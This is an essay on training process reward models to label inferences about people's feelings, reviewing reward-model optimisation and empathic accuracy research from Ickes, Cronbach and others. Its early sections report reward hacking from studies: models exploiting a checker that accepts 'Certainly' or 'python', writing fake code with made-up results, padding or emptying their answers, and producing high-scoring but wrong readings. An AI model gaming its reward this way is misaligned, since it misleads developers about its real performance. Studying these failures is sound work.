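With self-reports as labels, the calibrated statement scores highest by a wide margin. With observers' labels, it scores 0.11 lower than a flat "relieved", and predicting the observers' labels scores highest. The random split does badly in both columns because a reward for naming one feeling always favours the most likely one, even when the labels are perfect.

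Most PRMs use no such scoring rule. They would score the sentence "she may be relieved, but it is close to even" by how many annotators would accept it. Annotators might well accept it, because cautious statements are hard to fault, and the policy could then learn to hedge about everything. They might equally prefer a confident reading. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses a reward model that, among answers above a minimum level of confidence, never scores a more confident answer below a less confident one. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers then makes calibration worse, even if the reward model makes no random errors.

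### Optimising against the score

The PRM copies the observers' errors, and optimising a policy against it magnifies them. A reading's score can be written as $a = p + d$, where $p$ is the score it should get and $d$ is the amount by which observers overrate it. A policy optimised for high $a$ will tend to find readings with a high $d$, and if $d$ varies more than $p$ among the available readings, $d$ mostly determines which one it selects.

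*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model produces two ordinary outputs 49 per cent of the time each and a strange one 2 per cent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model looks sound on the ordinary outputs because it scores the better one higher. But a policy trained hard enough on these scores will end up producing the strange output, which has the highest score and the lowest true acceptability. In a conversation about feelings, the strange output might be an elaborate account of somebody's hidden grief that annotators find perceptive but that is usually wrong. Such steps are rare before training, so a check of the PRM at that stage would hardly detect them.

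*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, in general, behaviour that maximises step rewards also maximises the final outcome only if the cumulative step rewards rank the best actions first. One strict reversal in that ranking is enough to break this link. In practice, the damage depends on how hard the policy optimises. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance, as measured by a better reward model. This happened both in reinforcement learning and when the reward model only picked the best of many samples, so selection is safer but can still lower performance.

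The best controlled evidence on which errors do harm comes from arithmetic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker to which they deliberately added errors. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word, continued to reason mostly correctly, and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcomes differed because answers beginning "Certainly" tended to be sound, while those with Python code tended to be wrong.

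The error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. In one comparison, a checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the true value made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models. A developer who measures how often annotators misjudge feelings would therefore learn less than they might hope about the policy that the labels will produce. It matters more whether the policy can find the misjudged readings and repeat them, which would be very easy with a reading such as "relieved" after a thank-you.

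Wrong rejections did less harm in these experiments because the models found a way round them. A model that got no reward for correct answers in English learned to give them in Chinese. I think wrong rejections would do more harm when the labels are about feelings, because annotators reject the reading itself. If they reject "she is thanking them so that she can close the chat", a policy can't express that reading in any other form that they would accept, so it will stop making it.

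PRMs already show similar weaknesses on ordinary reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment, 43 per cent of a policy's gain in PRM reward vanished when its answers were rephrased, so the wording accounted for much of the gain. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained only on the scores of a supervised PRM started giving empty or very short answers after about 30 iterations. Zheng and colleagues describe policies that pad their reasoning with wordy, empty steps. A confident but mistaken account of what somebody feels is harder to recognise as a failure than an empty answer.

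### Adding annotators

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take the majority. If three annotators are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

That is a useful gain, and more annotators would add to it. But if the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one annotator. Taking a majority can even increase the error. Observers accept "relieved" after the polite reply 90 per cent of the time, and a majority of three accepts it 97 per cent of the time, which is further from the true figure of 55 per cent.

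Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a panel of nine language models has. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that human panels have about twice as many effective votes, but the reference standard was itself a human majority. A mistake that most people share would count as a correct answer in that comparison, and those are the mistakes that matter most when people label feelings.

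There is also a limit on how well labels can match self-reports, because self-reports contain errors too. If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated to each other, the correlation $r_{xy}$ between the measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

$$r_{xy} \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Psychologists call this weakening of the correlation attenuation. If the annotators' ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the self-reports 0.6, the highest possible correlation between them is 0.69. Using enough annotators could bring the reliability of their ratings close to 1, but that would raise the maximum only to 0.77. A modest correlation with self-reports therefore doesn't prove that the annotators read people badly.

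### Labels from sampled continuations

Labels from sampled continuations need a known answer. Suppose the answer for the airline chat is the reply "Your suitcase will arrive by six." In another invented case, the passenger is exhausted and wants the conversation to end. Seven of eight continuations from the false reading, "she is relieved", reach that reply, but only four of eight from the true reading do, because the others apologise again. The false step gets a soft label of 0.875 and the true one gets 0.5, though both get a hard label of 1.

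In mathematics, researchers treat such results as noise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a right step can also get too low a label if the continuations go wrong later. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps with only a few lucky successes act like wrong steps with flipped labels, and *SCAN* (2025) finds that the method tends to place the first error too late. Better sampling can reduce these problems, but it would not help the airline, because the continuations from "she is relieved" contain no mistake. The false reading does lead to the keyed reply, and more samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often.

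Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, identify a further problem with using the success rate itself as a step reward. They construct a task in which the policy that earns the most of this reward falls at least a third short of the best possible result. Rewarding a step's advantage, which is the change it makes to the success rate, avoids this problem. If 80 per cent of continuations succeed before the step and 87.5 per cent succeed after it, the advantage is 0.075. But success still means reaching the keyed reply, so a false reading can have a large advantage.

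### Outcome rewards as an alternative

The main theorem of Jia and colleagues bears on whether developers need step labels in the first place. It covers learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total reward. Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, and then trains on these estimates as if someone had observed them. With $n$ attempts of $H$ steps each, the error in estimating how good a policy is grows no faster than

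$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $C$ measures how much more often the policy visits any situation and action than the recorded attempts did. Apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, learning from totals needs no more data than learning from step rewards.

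This is surprising because errors in the estimated steps could cancel out in the total. One step might be 0.3 too high and the next 0.3 too low. The proof handles this by using situations that many attempts pass through, where errors that cancel on one route would show up on another. In a language model, though, the situation normally includes all the text so far, so two chains of reasoning that have diverged never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is then essentially as large as for whole attempts, and their bound loses its advantage.

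The theorem also assumes that the total is exactly the sum of the true step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. A passenger's satisfaction with a chat isn't such a sum, since she may be pleased simply because the suitcase is coming. More importantly, the step labels in the comparison are the true rewards. The theorem therefore shows that, under these conditions, correct feedback on steps has little statistical advantage over correct feedback on totals, but not how either compares with observers' guesses.

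Outside these conditions, step rewards can be far more useful than totals. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data. Totals often suffice there too, but the paper constructs a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes exponentially more data than learning from step rewards as the reward function gains dimensions. Experimental results are also mixed. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model trained only on final results also became better at finding faulty steps, while another improved on final results but later got worse at this. Like the theorem of Jia and colleagues, the exponential advantage of step rewards depends on the rewards being true. With the airline's labels, step rewards would teach a policy sooner the mistaken rule that polite passengers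 are relieved and blunt ones are not.

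## Laboratory studies of empathic accuracy

In laboratory studies, psychologists ask people what they felt at particular moments and compare the answers with other people's guesses. Airlines don't collect such reports from passengers after each message. Psychologists call the match between an observer's inference and the target's self-report *empathic accuracy*. It doesn't imply kindness, since a swindler who reads his victims well can score as high as a good friend.

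In an early test that Dymond published in 1949, two people who had just met rated themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence and friendliness, and tried to predict each other's ratings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy*, critics including Cronbach pointed out that people could do well on this test without reading the particular person they had met, and the criticism held up research for some time. William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, later revived the research by asking about specific thoughts and feelings at specific moments.

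### Stopping the tape

Ickes's review chapter *Empathic accuracy* (2016) describes his procedure. Two people sit down in what they think is a waiting room, and the experimenter leaves on a pretext. A hidden camera films them for six minutes. The experimenter then returns, explains the filming, and asks for permission to use the film. Each person watches it alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches it again. This time an assistant pauses it at the partner's stops, and the viewer writes down what the partner was probably thinking or feeling. Finally, five to eight raters compare each inference with the partner's own report. They give 0 for essentially different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content.

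In another version, observers watch a film of a conversation they took no part in. They all judge the same targets, so researchers can compare the observers with one another. This version is closer to an annotator's work.

Suppose that Nadia has just met Paul, that she stops the film four times, and that two raters score his inferences:

| Nadia's report | Paul's inference | Raters' scores | Average |
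|---|---|---|---|
| "worried I was talking too much" | "she was a bit nervous" | 1, 1 | 1 |
| "wondering when the experimenter would come back" | "enjoying the conversation" | 0, 0 | 0 |
| "annoyed that he interrupted me" | "irritated with me" | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| "thinking about my exam" | "trying to think of a question" | 0, 0 | 0 |

Paul earns 2.5 points out of a possible 8, or 31 per cent, but the share of his inferences that were correct depends on how "correct" is defined. He was right at two stops out of four if similar content counts, and at none if both raters must give full marks. In general, when the average score is 30 per cent, between 40 and 70 per cent of inferences can be entirely wrong, depending on how many points came from partial matches. A developer who wanted to label steps 1 or 0 from such data would have to choose a cut-off, and that choice would change many of the labels.

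The raters' scores are judgements too. In one example from Hall and Schmid Mast's *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (2007), the target had written "BORED!". An observer who thought the target was "kind of interested" got 0, one who wrote that the target was uninterested, bored and uncomfortable got 2, and one who wrote "calm, just listening; no emotion" got 1. A stricter rater might have given the last answer 0. The study's two raters mostly agreed, with a median correlation of .80 across the 16 items, and Ickes reports a reliability of about .90 for groups of six to eight. Raters also have an easier job than annotators because they can read the target's own words. They may disagree about how close "calm" is to "bored", but they don't have to guess what the target felt.

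A more serious problem is that the targets choose where the film stops. When it stops, Paul knows that Nadia noticed something in herself at that moment. A model reviewing a conversation gets no such hint. It may write "Nadia feels annoyed" at a point where she felt nothing in particular, an error that Ickes's scores don't count. The scores also leave out feelings that Nadia forgot or never noticed, which might well be harder to read. Some researchers avoid part of this problem by stopping the film at fixed intervals.

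Nadia may also censor what she writes because she knows that researchers will read it. If she found Paul repulsive, she might write "a bit bored". An observer who recognised her disgust would then score lower than one who was misled by her politeness.

### Rating feelings from moment to moment

*Empathy: A Physiological Substrate* (Levenson and Ruef, 1992) introduced a different method. The target watches a film of themselves and turns a dial or moves a slider to show how good or bad they felt at each moment, often on a nine-point scale. Observers watch the same film and rate how they think the target felt in the same way. Researchers then usually correlate the two series of ratings. Nobody has to choose where to stop the film or judge whether two phrases mean the same thing.

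A correlation compares the pattern of the ratings but ignores their level. Suppose that a target rates her feelings at five moments as 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4, where 5 is neutral, and an observer gives 7, 8, 9, 8 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the observer thought she was happy throughout and she was never far from neutral. The *concordance correlation*, or CCC, also penalises differences in level and spread:

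$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two series, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means. In the example, the covariance and both variances are 0.56 and the means differ by 3, so the CCC is $1.12/10.12$, or about 0.11. The level matters for step labels because an annotator who saw the target as this observer does would wrongly accept "she feels happy" at all five moments.

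The dial records only how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, so it can't distinguish anger from fear, or annoyance at Paul from worry about an exam. When Lewis (2014) measured accuracy by both methods, the scores were uncorrelated. So a person who is good at following the ups and downs of somebody's mood may not be good at saying what the mood is about. A step such as "Nadia is annoyed that he interrupted her" requires the second ability, which Ickes's method tests more directly.

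*It Takes Two* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2008) examined how observers and targets each contribute to empathic accuracy. The researchers filmed people talking about emotional events in their own lives, and had both the speakers and a group of observers continuously rate the speakers' feelings. Observers who described themselves as strongly affected by other people's emotions were more accurate, but only with speakers who described themselves as expressive. Screening annotators for this kind of empathy might therefore improve labels mainly for people who show what they feel.

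### Typical scores

A percentage from Ickes's method means little without a chance level. To estimate one, researchers shuffle an observer's inferences so that each is paired with the wrong moment, and have raters score the mismatched pairs. Ickes, Stinson and colleagues (1990), who studied pairs of strangers consisting of a man and a woman, found that such pairs earn about 5 per cent. Shuffling removes credit for reading the right moment, but observers can still gain from knowing how people usually feel when a conversation takes a certain turn. The later chapter gives these typical scores:

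| Who infers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shuffled inferences | about 5% |
| Strangers | about 20% |
| Close friends | about 30% |
| Married couples | usually no more than 35% |

Ickes said in an interview with Bye (2011), *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, that the upper limit of empathic accuracy for individuals is around 60 per cent. One reason he gave is that people do not reveal everything on their minds. He also speculated that evolution may have worked against perfect mind-reading because it would lead people to give strangers what their own children need, but he did not know how anyone could test this.

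Stinson and Ickes (1992) found that pairs of male friends had higher empathic accuracy than pairs of male strangers. The friends also talked more and were more alike, but neither difference accounted for their higher accuracy, which came mostly from what they already knew about each other. This knowledge helped most when their partner was thinking about something that had happened, or might happen, somewhere else. An annotator reading one message from a stranger has none of this knowledge, and a longer excerpt would supply only some of it.

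People are also poor judges of how well they read others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 1990 study, participants' ratings of their own empathic accuracy did not correlate with their scores. A developer who kept only the labels annotators felt sure about might therefore discard good labels along with bad ones, and would need targets' reports to check whether this had happened.

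Effort has some effect on empathic accuracy. Ickes told Bye that women tend to try harder on these tasks once someone reminds them that women are supposed to be empathic. Paying men according to their accuracy closed the gap between men and women. Pay might improve annotators' work too, but the men in those experiments earned money for matching what the target had reported. Most annotation projects have no such report, and if they pay for agreement with other annotators instead, they reward people for predicting the usual answer.

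Some observers also err in a consistent direction. In the same interview, Ickes described research in which husbands watched a woman tell a therapist about her marital problems. When she became distraught, the non-abusive men reported sympathy, and the more sympathy they reported, the more accurate they were. Abusive men reported contempt at the same moments and were much less accurate. Many of them believed that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men.

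None of these scores translates directly into an error rate for step labels. Paul had to work out what Nadia was thinking, while an annotator only has to accept or reject a sentence. An annotator could be right to accept "Nadia feels annoyed" without knowing what annoyed her. So people who average 20 per cent on Ickes's scale could still label a much larger share of steps correctly. But annotators may also accept a plausible sentence that is false.

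### Words, voices and faces

Most annotators who label a model's reasoning see only text. Hall and Schmid Mast tested what people lose when they have only text. They filmed pairs of students arguing over which movies of the past ten years had been the most influential. The student who got more of their choices onto a joint list won two dollars. Afterwards the targets watched the recording and reported their thoughts and feelings in the usual way. The researchers chose eight clear examples of thoughts and eight of feelings from six targets' reports, and cut a clip of about half a minute leading up to each. They then presented the clips to 197 other students, some with picture and sound, some with sound only, some with picture only and some as a written transcript.

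The average over all groups was 6.87 points out of 32, or 21 per cent, against 1.89 for shuffled inferences. Among the students who received Ickes's standard instruction to infer "thoughts and feelings", the scores were:

| What the observers had | All 16 items (out of 32) | The 8 feelings (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 9.06 | 5.00 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 3.96 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 3.38 |
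| Silent film | 4.15 | 2.29 |

Students with the transcript scored about a third lower than students with the full film. They also scored significantly lower than those who only listened, so tone of voice carried information that the words did not. Adding the picture to the sound made no significant difference. Students with the silent film scored lowest, though not significantly lower than those with the transcript. When the researchers asked other students to infer only feelings, those with the silent film got 2.94 of the 16 points for feelings and those with the transcript again got 3.38. Hall and Schmid Mast infer that people pay more attention to faces and gestures when they are thinking about feelings.

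Other experiments also suggest that accuracy depends mainly on words. Gesn and Ickes (1999) found that removing the picture lowered accuracy by about 4 per cent, while filtering the sound to make the words unintelligible lowered it by 59 per cent. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009) gave observers picture and sound, picture only or sound only, and used continuous ratings. They found that accuracy depended mainly on the sound, especially the words.

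That is encouraging for anyone who labels text, but part of the result may come from how targets report their feelings. Nadia reports hers afterwards, while watching a recording of herself with the sound on. Hall and Schmid Mast point out that targets may partly reconstruct what they felt from what they hear themselves say. Observers who rely on the words would then match the report more often, even if the words were a poor guide to the original feeling. Targets are told to write down only what they distinctly remember, and the researchers think a large bias unlikely, but they can't exclude it. Continuous ratings have the same weakness. One could test for it by having some targets report while watching a silent recording, to see whether the advantage of words shrinks.

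In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) filmed nine men from the Middle East answering interview questions, and had 326 White American students infer the men's thoughts and feelings. The researchers rated how closely each inference followed what the man was saying at that moment. Inferences that stayed closer to the spoken words were more accurate, so a literal reading was a good strategy on average.

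Inferring people's thoughts from their words works less well when they are thinking something other than what they are saying. Hodges and Kezer use *transparency* for the match between what targets say and what they report having in mind, and observers generally do better with transparent targets. Low transparency need not involve dishonesty, since someone may be tactful or thinking about something else. A PRM that learned to always treat the words as accurate would fail on people who write "I'm fine" when they are hurt, so developers would need to test it separately on such messages.

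A transcript of speech also differs from a typed chat. Nadia could rely on her voice and face while she spoke, whereas someone typing a message knows that the reader will have only the words and may put more of the feeling into them. Hodges and Kezer add that reading a transcript is harder work than listening, which may explain some of the difference in scores. The loss of a third might therefore overstate what annotators lose with typed messages. But people can also hide a feeling more easily in writing, because the reader can't hear their voice.

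### Training observers with the target's own answers

If observers can learn from a target's self-reports, a reward model might too. *Empathic Accuracy in a Clinically Relevant Setting* (Marangoni, Garcia and colleagues, 1995) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether observers can. Observers watched films of three clients in simulated therapy sessions. Each film stopped at 30 points where the client had reported a thought or feeling, and observers inferred what it was. During the task, some observers also received feedback telling them what the client had reported.

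Observers generally became more accurate as they saw more of a client, even without feedback, and they improved faster with it. Some clients remained harder to read than others. Ickes, who took part in the study, later told Bye that in his group's research a single session of feedback raised accuracy for a particular target by about 10 per cent on average. He may have meant ten points on the 100-point scale, which is as much as the difference in accuracy between strangers and close friends, or a tenth of the observer's score, which would raise someone from 25 per cent to only 27.5.

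The feedback contained more information than a step label does. An observer who wrote "she is angry with her husband" might learn that the client had written "ashamed of having shouted at him". From a label of 0, the observer would have learned only that the inference was wrong. The closest equivalent in process supervision would be to show the model the self-report or have the target correct the step. Because observers improved without any feedback, a developer should also check how much a model gains from seeing more of the conversation.

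In the same study, observers who did well with one client tended to do well with the others (Cronbach's alpha = .86). This suggests that developers could choose annotators by testing them against targets' own reports. However, the three clients were in similar situations, so some observers may have done well partly because they knew or cared about the kinds of problems that clients bring to therapy. Those observers might do no better than average with people in other situations, such as angry airline passengers.

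For a model that talks to many strangers, it matters more whether feedback from some people helps with others. Barone, Hutchings and colleagues (2005), in *Increasing Empathic Accuracy Through Practice and Feedback in a Clinical Interviewing Course*, tested this with first-year graduate students in clinical psychology. All the students practised interviewing in role-plays for a semester. In two of the five classes, they also wrote down what the "client" was thinking and feeling, and then heard the answer from the classmate who had played the part. Before and after this training, students in all five classes watched parts of a real therapy session and inferred the client's thoughts and feelings, which she had reported while watching the film with her therapist. Fifty-four students completed both tests. Their average scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, were:

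| | Feelings, before | Feelings, after | Thoughts, before | Thoughts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (23 students) | 0.93 | 1.24 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Without feedback (31 students) | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

At the end, the students who had received feedback were significantly better at inferring feelings, by 0.23 points (11.5 per cent of the maximum), but no better at inferring thoughts. The gain is notable because they had practised on classmates and were tested on a woman they had never met.

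I would not put much weight on this result, though. The rise from 0.93 to 1.24 is not by itself evidence of learning, because the second test was easier. When Barone and colleagues gave both tests to 21 untrained students in a single sitting, the students scored about 0.30 higher for feelings on the second, which is about as large as the trained group's gain. The case for training therefore depends on the difference between the groups, but the analysis found no significant interaction between group and test, so it did not establish that the trained students had improved more than the others. Students who had practised more often did not score higher at the end either.

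The two raters also had trouble scoring consistently. They began once they agreed on 90 per cent of practice items, but a check halfway through showed that their agreement on thoughts had fallen below 70 per cent. They revised their rules, practised until they were back at 90 per cent, and scored everything again. If trained raters can drift this far with the client's own words in front of them, a project that labels thousands of steps should repeat such checks throughout. The client's reports may also leave things out, because she could have been reluctant to write anything unflattering about the therapist sitting next to her.

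A later pair of experiments, *Nuancing Perspective*, gives firmer evidence, but only for a familiar target. The 398 participants watched several videos of a woman talking about her experiences and rated her emotions. Some were told what she had actually felt, and the rest were not. Those who received this feedback then rated her emotions in new videos more accurately. They may have learned to interpret her words and expressions, or only that she tends to give high ratings for sadness. Either would help with her next video, but the second would not help with anyone else.

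In all three studies, the comparison group received no feedback. No study included a group that learned what other observers thought the target felt, which is what ordinary annotation supplies. The results suggest that people can learn from a target's own answers, most clearly about that same target. They don't show how much better those answers are than the opinions of five annotators.

### Imagining and asking

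In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) report 25 experiments testing whether people judge someone more accurately when they try to take that person's perspective. They told some participants to do this and gave others no such instruction. The tasks included recognising emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies, and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people who were asked beforehand expected the instruction to help. It made participants rely less on their own perspective and sometimes made them more confident, but it did not consistently improve accuracy, which was slightly lower overall.

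In the final experiment, some participants could instead talk to the other person about the subject before predicting that person's answers. They became more accurate, which is unsurprising because they had heard some of the answers. This still fits with the other results, since participants who only imagined the other person's perspective gained no new information. Many of the tasks were about preferences, lies or posed expressions, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about spontaneous feelings. Even so, a developer should not expect much from telling annotators to imagine how Nadia felt, and would do better to ask her.

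## How much of empathic accuracy is knowledge of people in general

An observer can do well on an empathic accuracy test without learning anything about the person being judged. Suppose that four patients in a dentist's waiting room rate four of their feelings from 0 to 10. Ruth has not seen any of them, but she knows how people usually feel before a dental appointment, and she predicts the same four numbers for everyone:

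| | Nervous | Bored | Cheerful | Angry | Correlation with Ruth's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's prediction | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
| Iris | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | .96 |
| Cleo | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | .94 |
| Omar | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | .55 |

Ruth can't tell the four patients apart, but her average correlation is .86, and a developer who saw only that figure might hire her to label emotional inference steps. More than half of her squared error comes from Omar, who is much less nervous than most people at the dentist's.

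### Cronbach's components

Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, worked out the mathematics behind his criticism of tests such as Dymond's, and published a later version in 1955. Let $x_{oi}$ be the rating that target $o$ gives for feeling $i$, and $y_{oi}$ the observer's prediction of it. The error then splits into four parts:

$$y_{oi}-x_{oi}=(\bar y-\bar x)+\left[(\bar y_o-\bar y)-(\bar x_o-\bar x)\right]+\left[(\bar y_i-\bar y)-(\bar x_i-\bar x)\right]+(y'_{oi}-x'_{oi})$$

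Here $\bar x$ is the average of all the ratings, $\bar x_o$ is one target's average over all feelings, and $\bar x_i$ is the average for one feeling over all targets. The last term contains what remains of each rating after subtracting these averages. Each part measures a different kind of knowledge:

| Component | What the observer has to know |
|---|---|
| Elevation | how high people's ratings are overall |
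| Differential elevation | which people give higher ratings overall |
| Stereotype accuracy | which feelings people in general rate higher |
| Differential accuracy | how each person's pattern departs from the general one |

Ruth makes no errors on the first three components, so all of her error is in the fourth. Many later researchers call stereotype accuracy *normative accuracy*, and use *distinctive accuracy* for accuracy about how a particular target differs from the average. One way to measure distinctive accuracy is to subtract the average for each feeling from both the reports and the predictions, then correlate the remainders. Omar's reports leave −3, 0, 2 and 1. Ruth's predictions leave four zeros, so no correlation can be calculated. An observer who had noticed Omar humming and predicted 5, 5, 4 and 2 would be left with −2, 0, 1 and 1, which correlates with Omar's pattern at .98.

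Cronbach tried his method on eight candidates for interviewing jobs, who had interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers to questions such as how much at ease they had felt. The candidates were good at predicting which questions would get higher answers on average, with a mean correlation above .7. When they predicted how individuals would differ in their answers, the correlations were mostly positive but low. Cronbach warned against generalising from eight people.

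Cronbach also defined *assumed similarity*, the tendency to predict that others will answer as you would. Ruth could have got her numbers by imagining her own visit to the dentist. This works as long as she is typical, and any test that didn't separate the components would count it as insight. Some earlier researchers had reported correlations between "empathy" and "projection" scores, but Cronbach showed that the two scores share components and would overlap even if people answered at random. Dymond had found that people who judged others accurately were also easier to judge. Cronbach's explanation was that someone who uses the rating scale in the usual way is easy to predict, even for a stranger.

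### Separating truth from bias

A later method estimates how closely an observer's judgements follow the target's feelings and how closely they follow something else. West and Kenny (2011), in *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment*, write the judgement $J$ as a regression on the truth $T$, here the target's report, and a bias variable $B$ that the researcher chooses:

$$J-\bar T=b_0+t\,(T-\bar T)+b\,(B-\bar B)+e$$

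The constant $b_0$ is the directional bias, the average amount by which the observer's judgements are too high or too low. The coefficient $t$ is the change in the judgement when the target's report rises by one point with $B$ held constant. The coefficient $b$ is the change when $B$ rises by one point with the report held constant, and $e$ is the residual. If $B$ is the observer's own feeling, $b$ measures assumed similarity. If $B$ is how people usually feel in that situation, $b$ measures reliance on the typical reaction.

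Suppose an annotator rates nervousness in many situations, the reports and the typical ratings both average 5, and the estimates are $b_0=0.6$, $t=0.2$ and $b=0.7$. If Omar reports 4 at the dentist's, where the typical rating is 7, the annotator's predicted judgement of him is 6.8. If he had reported 9, it would be 7.8, so a five-point difference in his report changes the predicted judgement by only one point.

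In this model, a biased annotator can be accurate on average without responding to any individual. Even with $t=0$, the annotator's judgements would correlate with the reports across situations, because people are more nervous at the dentist's than at the baker's. A developer needs the targets' reports to find out whether $t$ is above zero, because annotators' labels alone contain no measure of $T$.

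### Reading the thoughts of new mothers

Lewis, Hodges and colleagues (2012), in *Reading Between the Minds*, tested how much stereotypes contribute to empathic accuracy. Their targets were 14 new mothers, filmed in interviews about having their first child. The observers, 161 students, each watched about 12 of the women on average and inferred each woman's first four thoughts. The researchers used Ickes's method to collect the women's thoughts and score the inferences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

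Other coders rated how characteristic each thought was of a typical new mother, from 1 to 4. A thought about how exhausting a newborn is scored 3.71, while one woman's sadness that "the pre-baby me has been lost" scored 1.71. Another group rated the students' inferences in the same way. The inference that the baby was now the woman's top priority and left her less time for herself scored 4.00, and the inference that she was disappointed to have had a child scored 1.33.

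The students' average accuracy was 24.2. When the researchers paired inferences with a different thought by the same woman, the score was still 20.3, and with a thought by a different woman it was 16.5. So inferences paired with the wrong mother still earned about two thirds of the students' score. Lewis and colleagues conclude that accuracy in their sample consisted largely of stereotype accuracy. The exact proportion is uncertain because four judges scored a sample of the mismatched pairs, while six had scored the real ones. These baselines are much higher than the 5 per cent that Ickes found for shuffled inferences in conversations between strangers, probably because all the women were talking about the same subject. A reward model for airline complaints or exam stress would have a similarly narrow subject, so its baseline would probably be high too.

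Typical inferences were more accurate, especially when the woman's thought was also typical. The statistical model gives these scores for inferences and thoughts one standard deviation above or below the average in typicality:

| | Typical thought | Atypical thought |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inference | 34.5 | 24.8 |
| Atypical inference | 18.1 | 20.9 |

When a thought did not fit the stereotype, typical inferences lost nearly ten points but still scored about four points higher than atypical ones, perhaps because most of the unusual guesses were wrong. The advantage of a typical inference shrank by 6.3 points for each standard deviation decrease in the thought's typicality. If that trend were linear, the advantage would disappear at about 1.6 standard deviations below average typicality and then reverse, but this is an extrapolation, since few of the study's 56 thoughts can have been that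 unusual. Adjusting for how hard each thought was to infer from the film barely changed the pattern.

The study measured how typical each thought was, rather than how typical each woman was. Differences between thoughts accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in accuracy, differences between observers for 7 per cent, and differences between the women for practically none. The same mother could therefore be easy to read at one moment and hard at the next. Labels that are correct for most of a person's messages may still be wrong when she feels something unexpected.

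Related studies found the same advantage for typical readings. In *Empathic Accuracy and the Use of Stereotypes*, a thesis at the University of Oregon, 145 students inferred the thoughts of one new mother and were more accurate about her more stereotypical thoughts. In Hodges and Kezer's study of Middle Eastern men, more stereotypical inferences were also more accurate, possibly because the students' stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had expected. Lewis and colleagues predict that relying on largely false stereotypes would make people less accurate, but they could not test this with the stereotype of new mothers as tired but happy.

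Knowledge of an individual can mislead in much the same way. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gesn and Ickes showed observers a film of someone discussing a personal problem, in its original order or with the parts shuffled. The original order helped observers form an impression of the person, but it made them more accurate only about thoughts that fitted the conversation.

### Agreement without accuracy

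Annotation projects usually lack self-reports, so they tend to judge labels by how well annotators agree. *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups* (Malloy, Albright and colleagues, 1997) explains Kenny's 1991 general model of what makes observers agree about a person. Observers agree more when they have seen the same behaviour, when they interpret behaviour in the same way, and when they talk to one another about the person. Their shared interpretation can still be wrong. For example, strangers who have exchanged no information can agree about someone's personality because they share a stereotype about attractive people.

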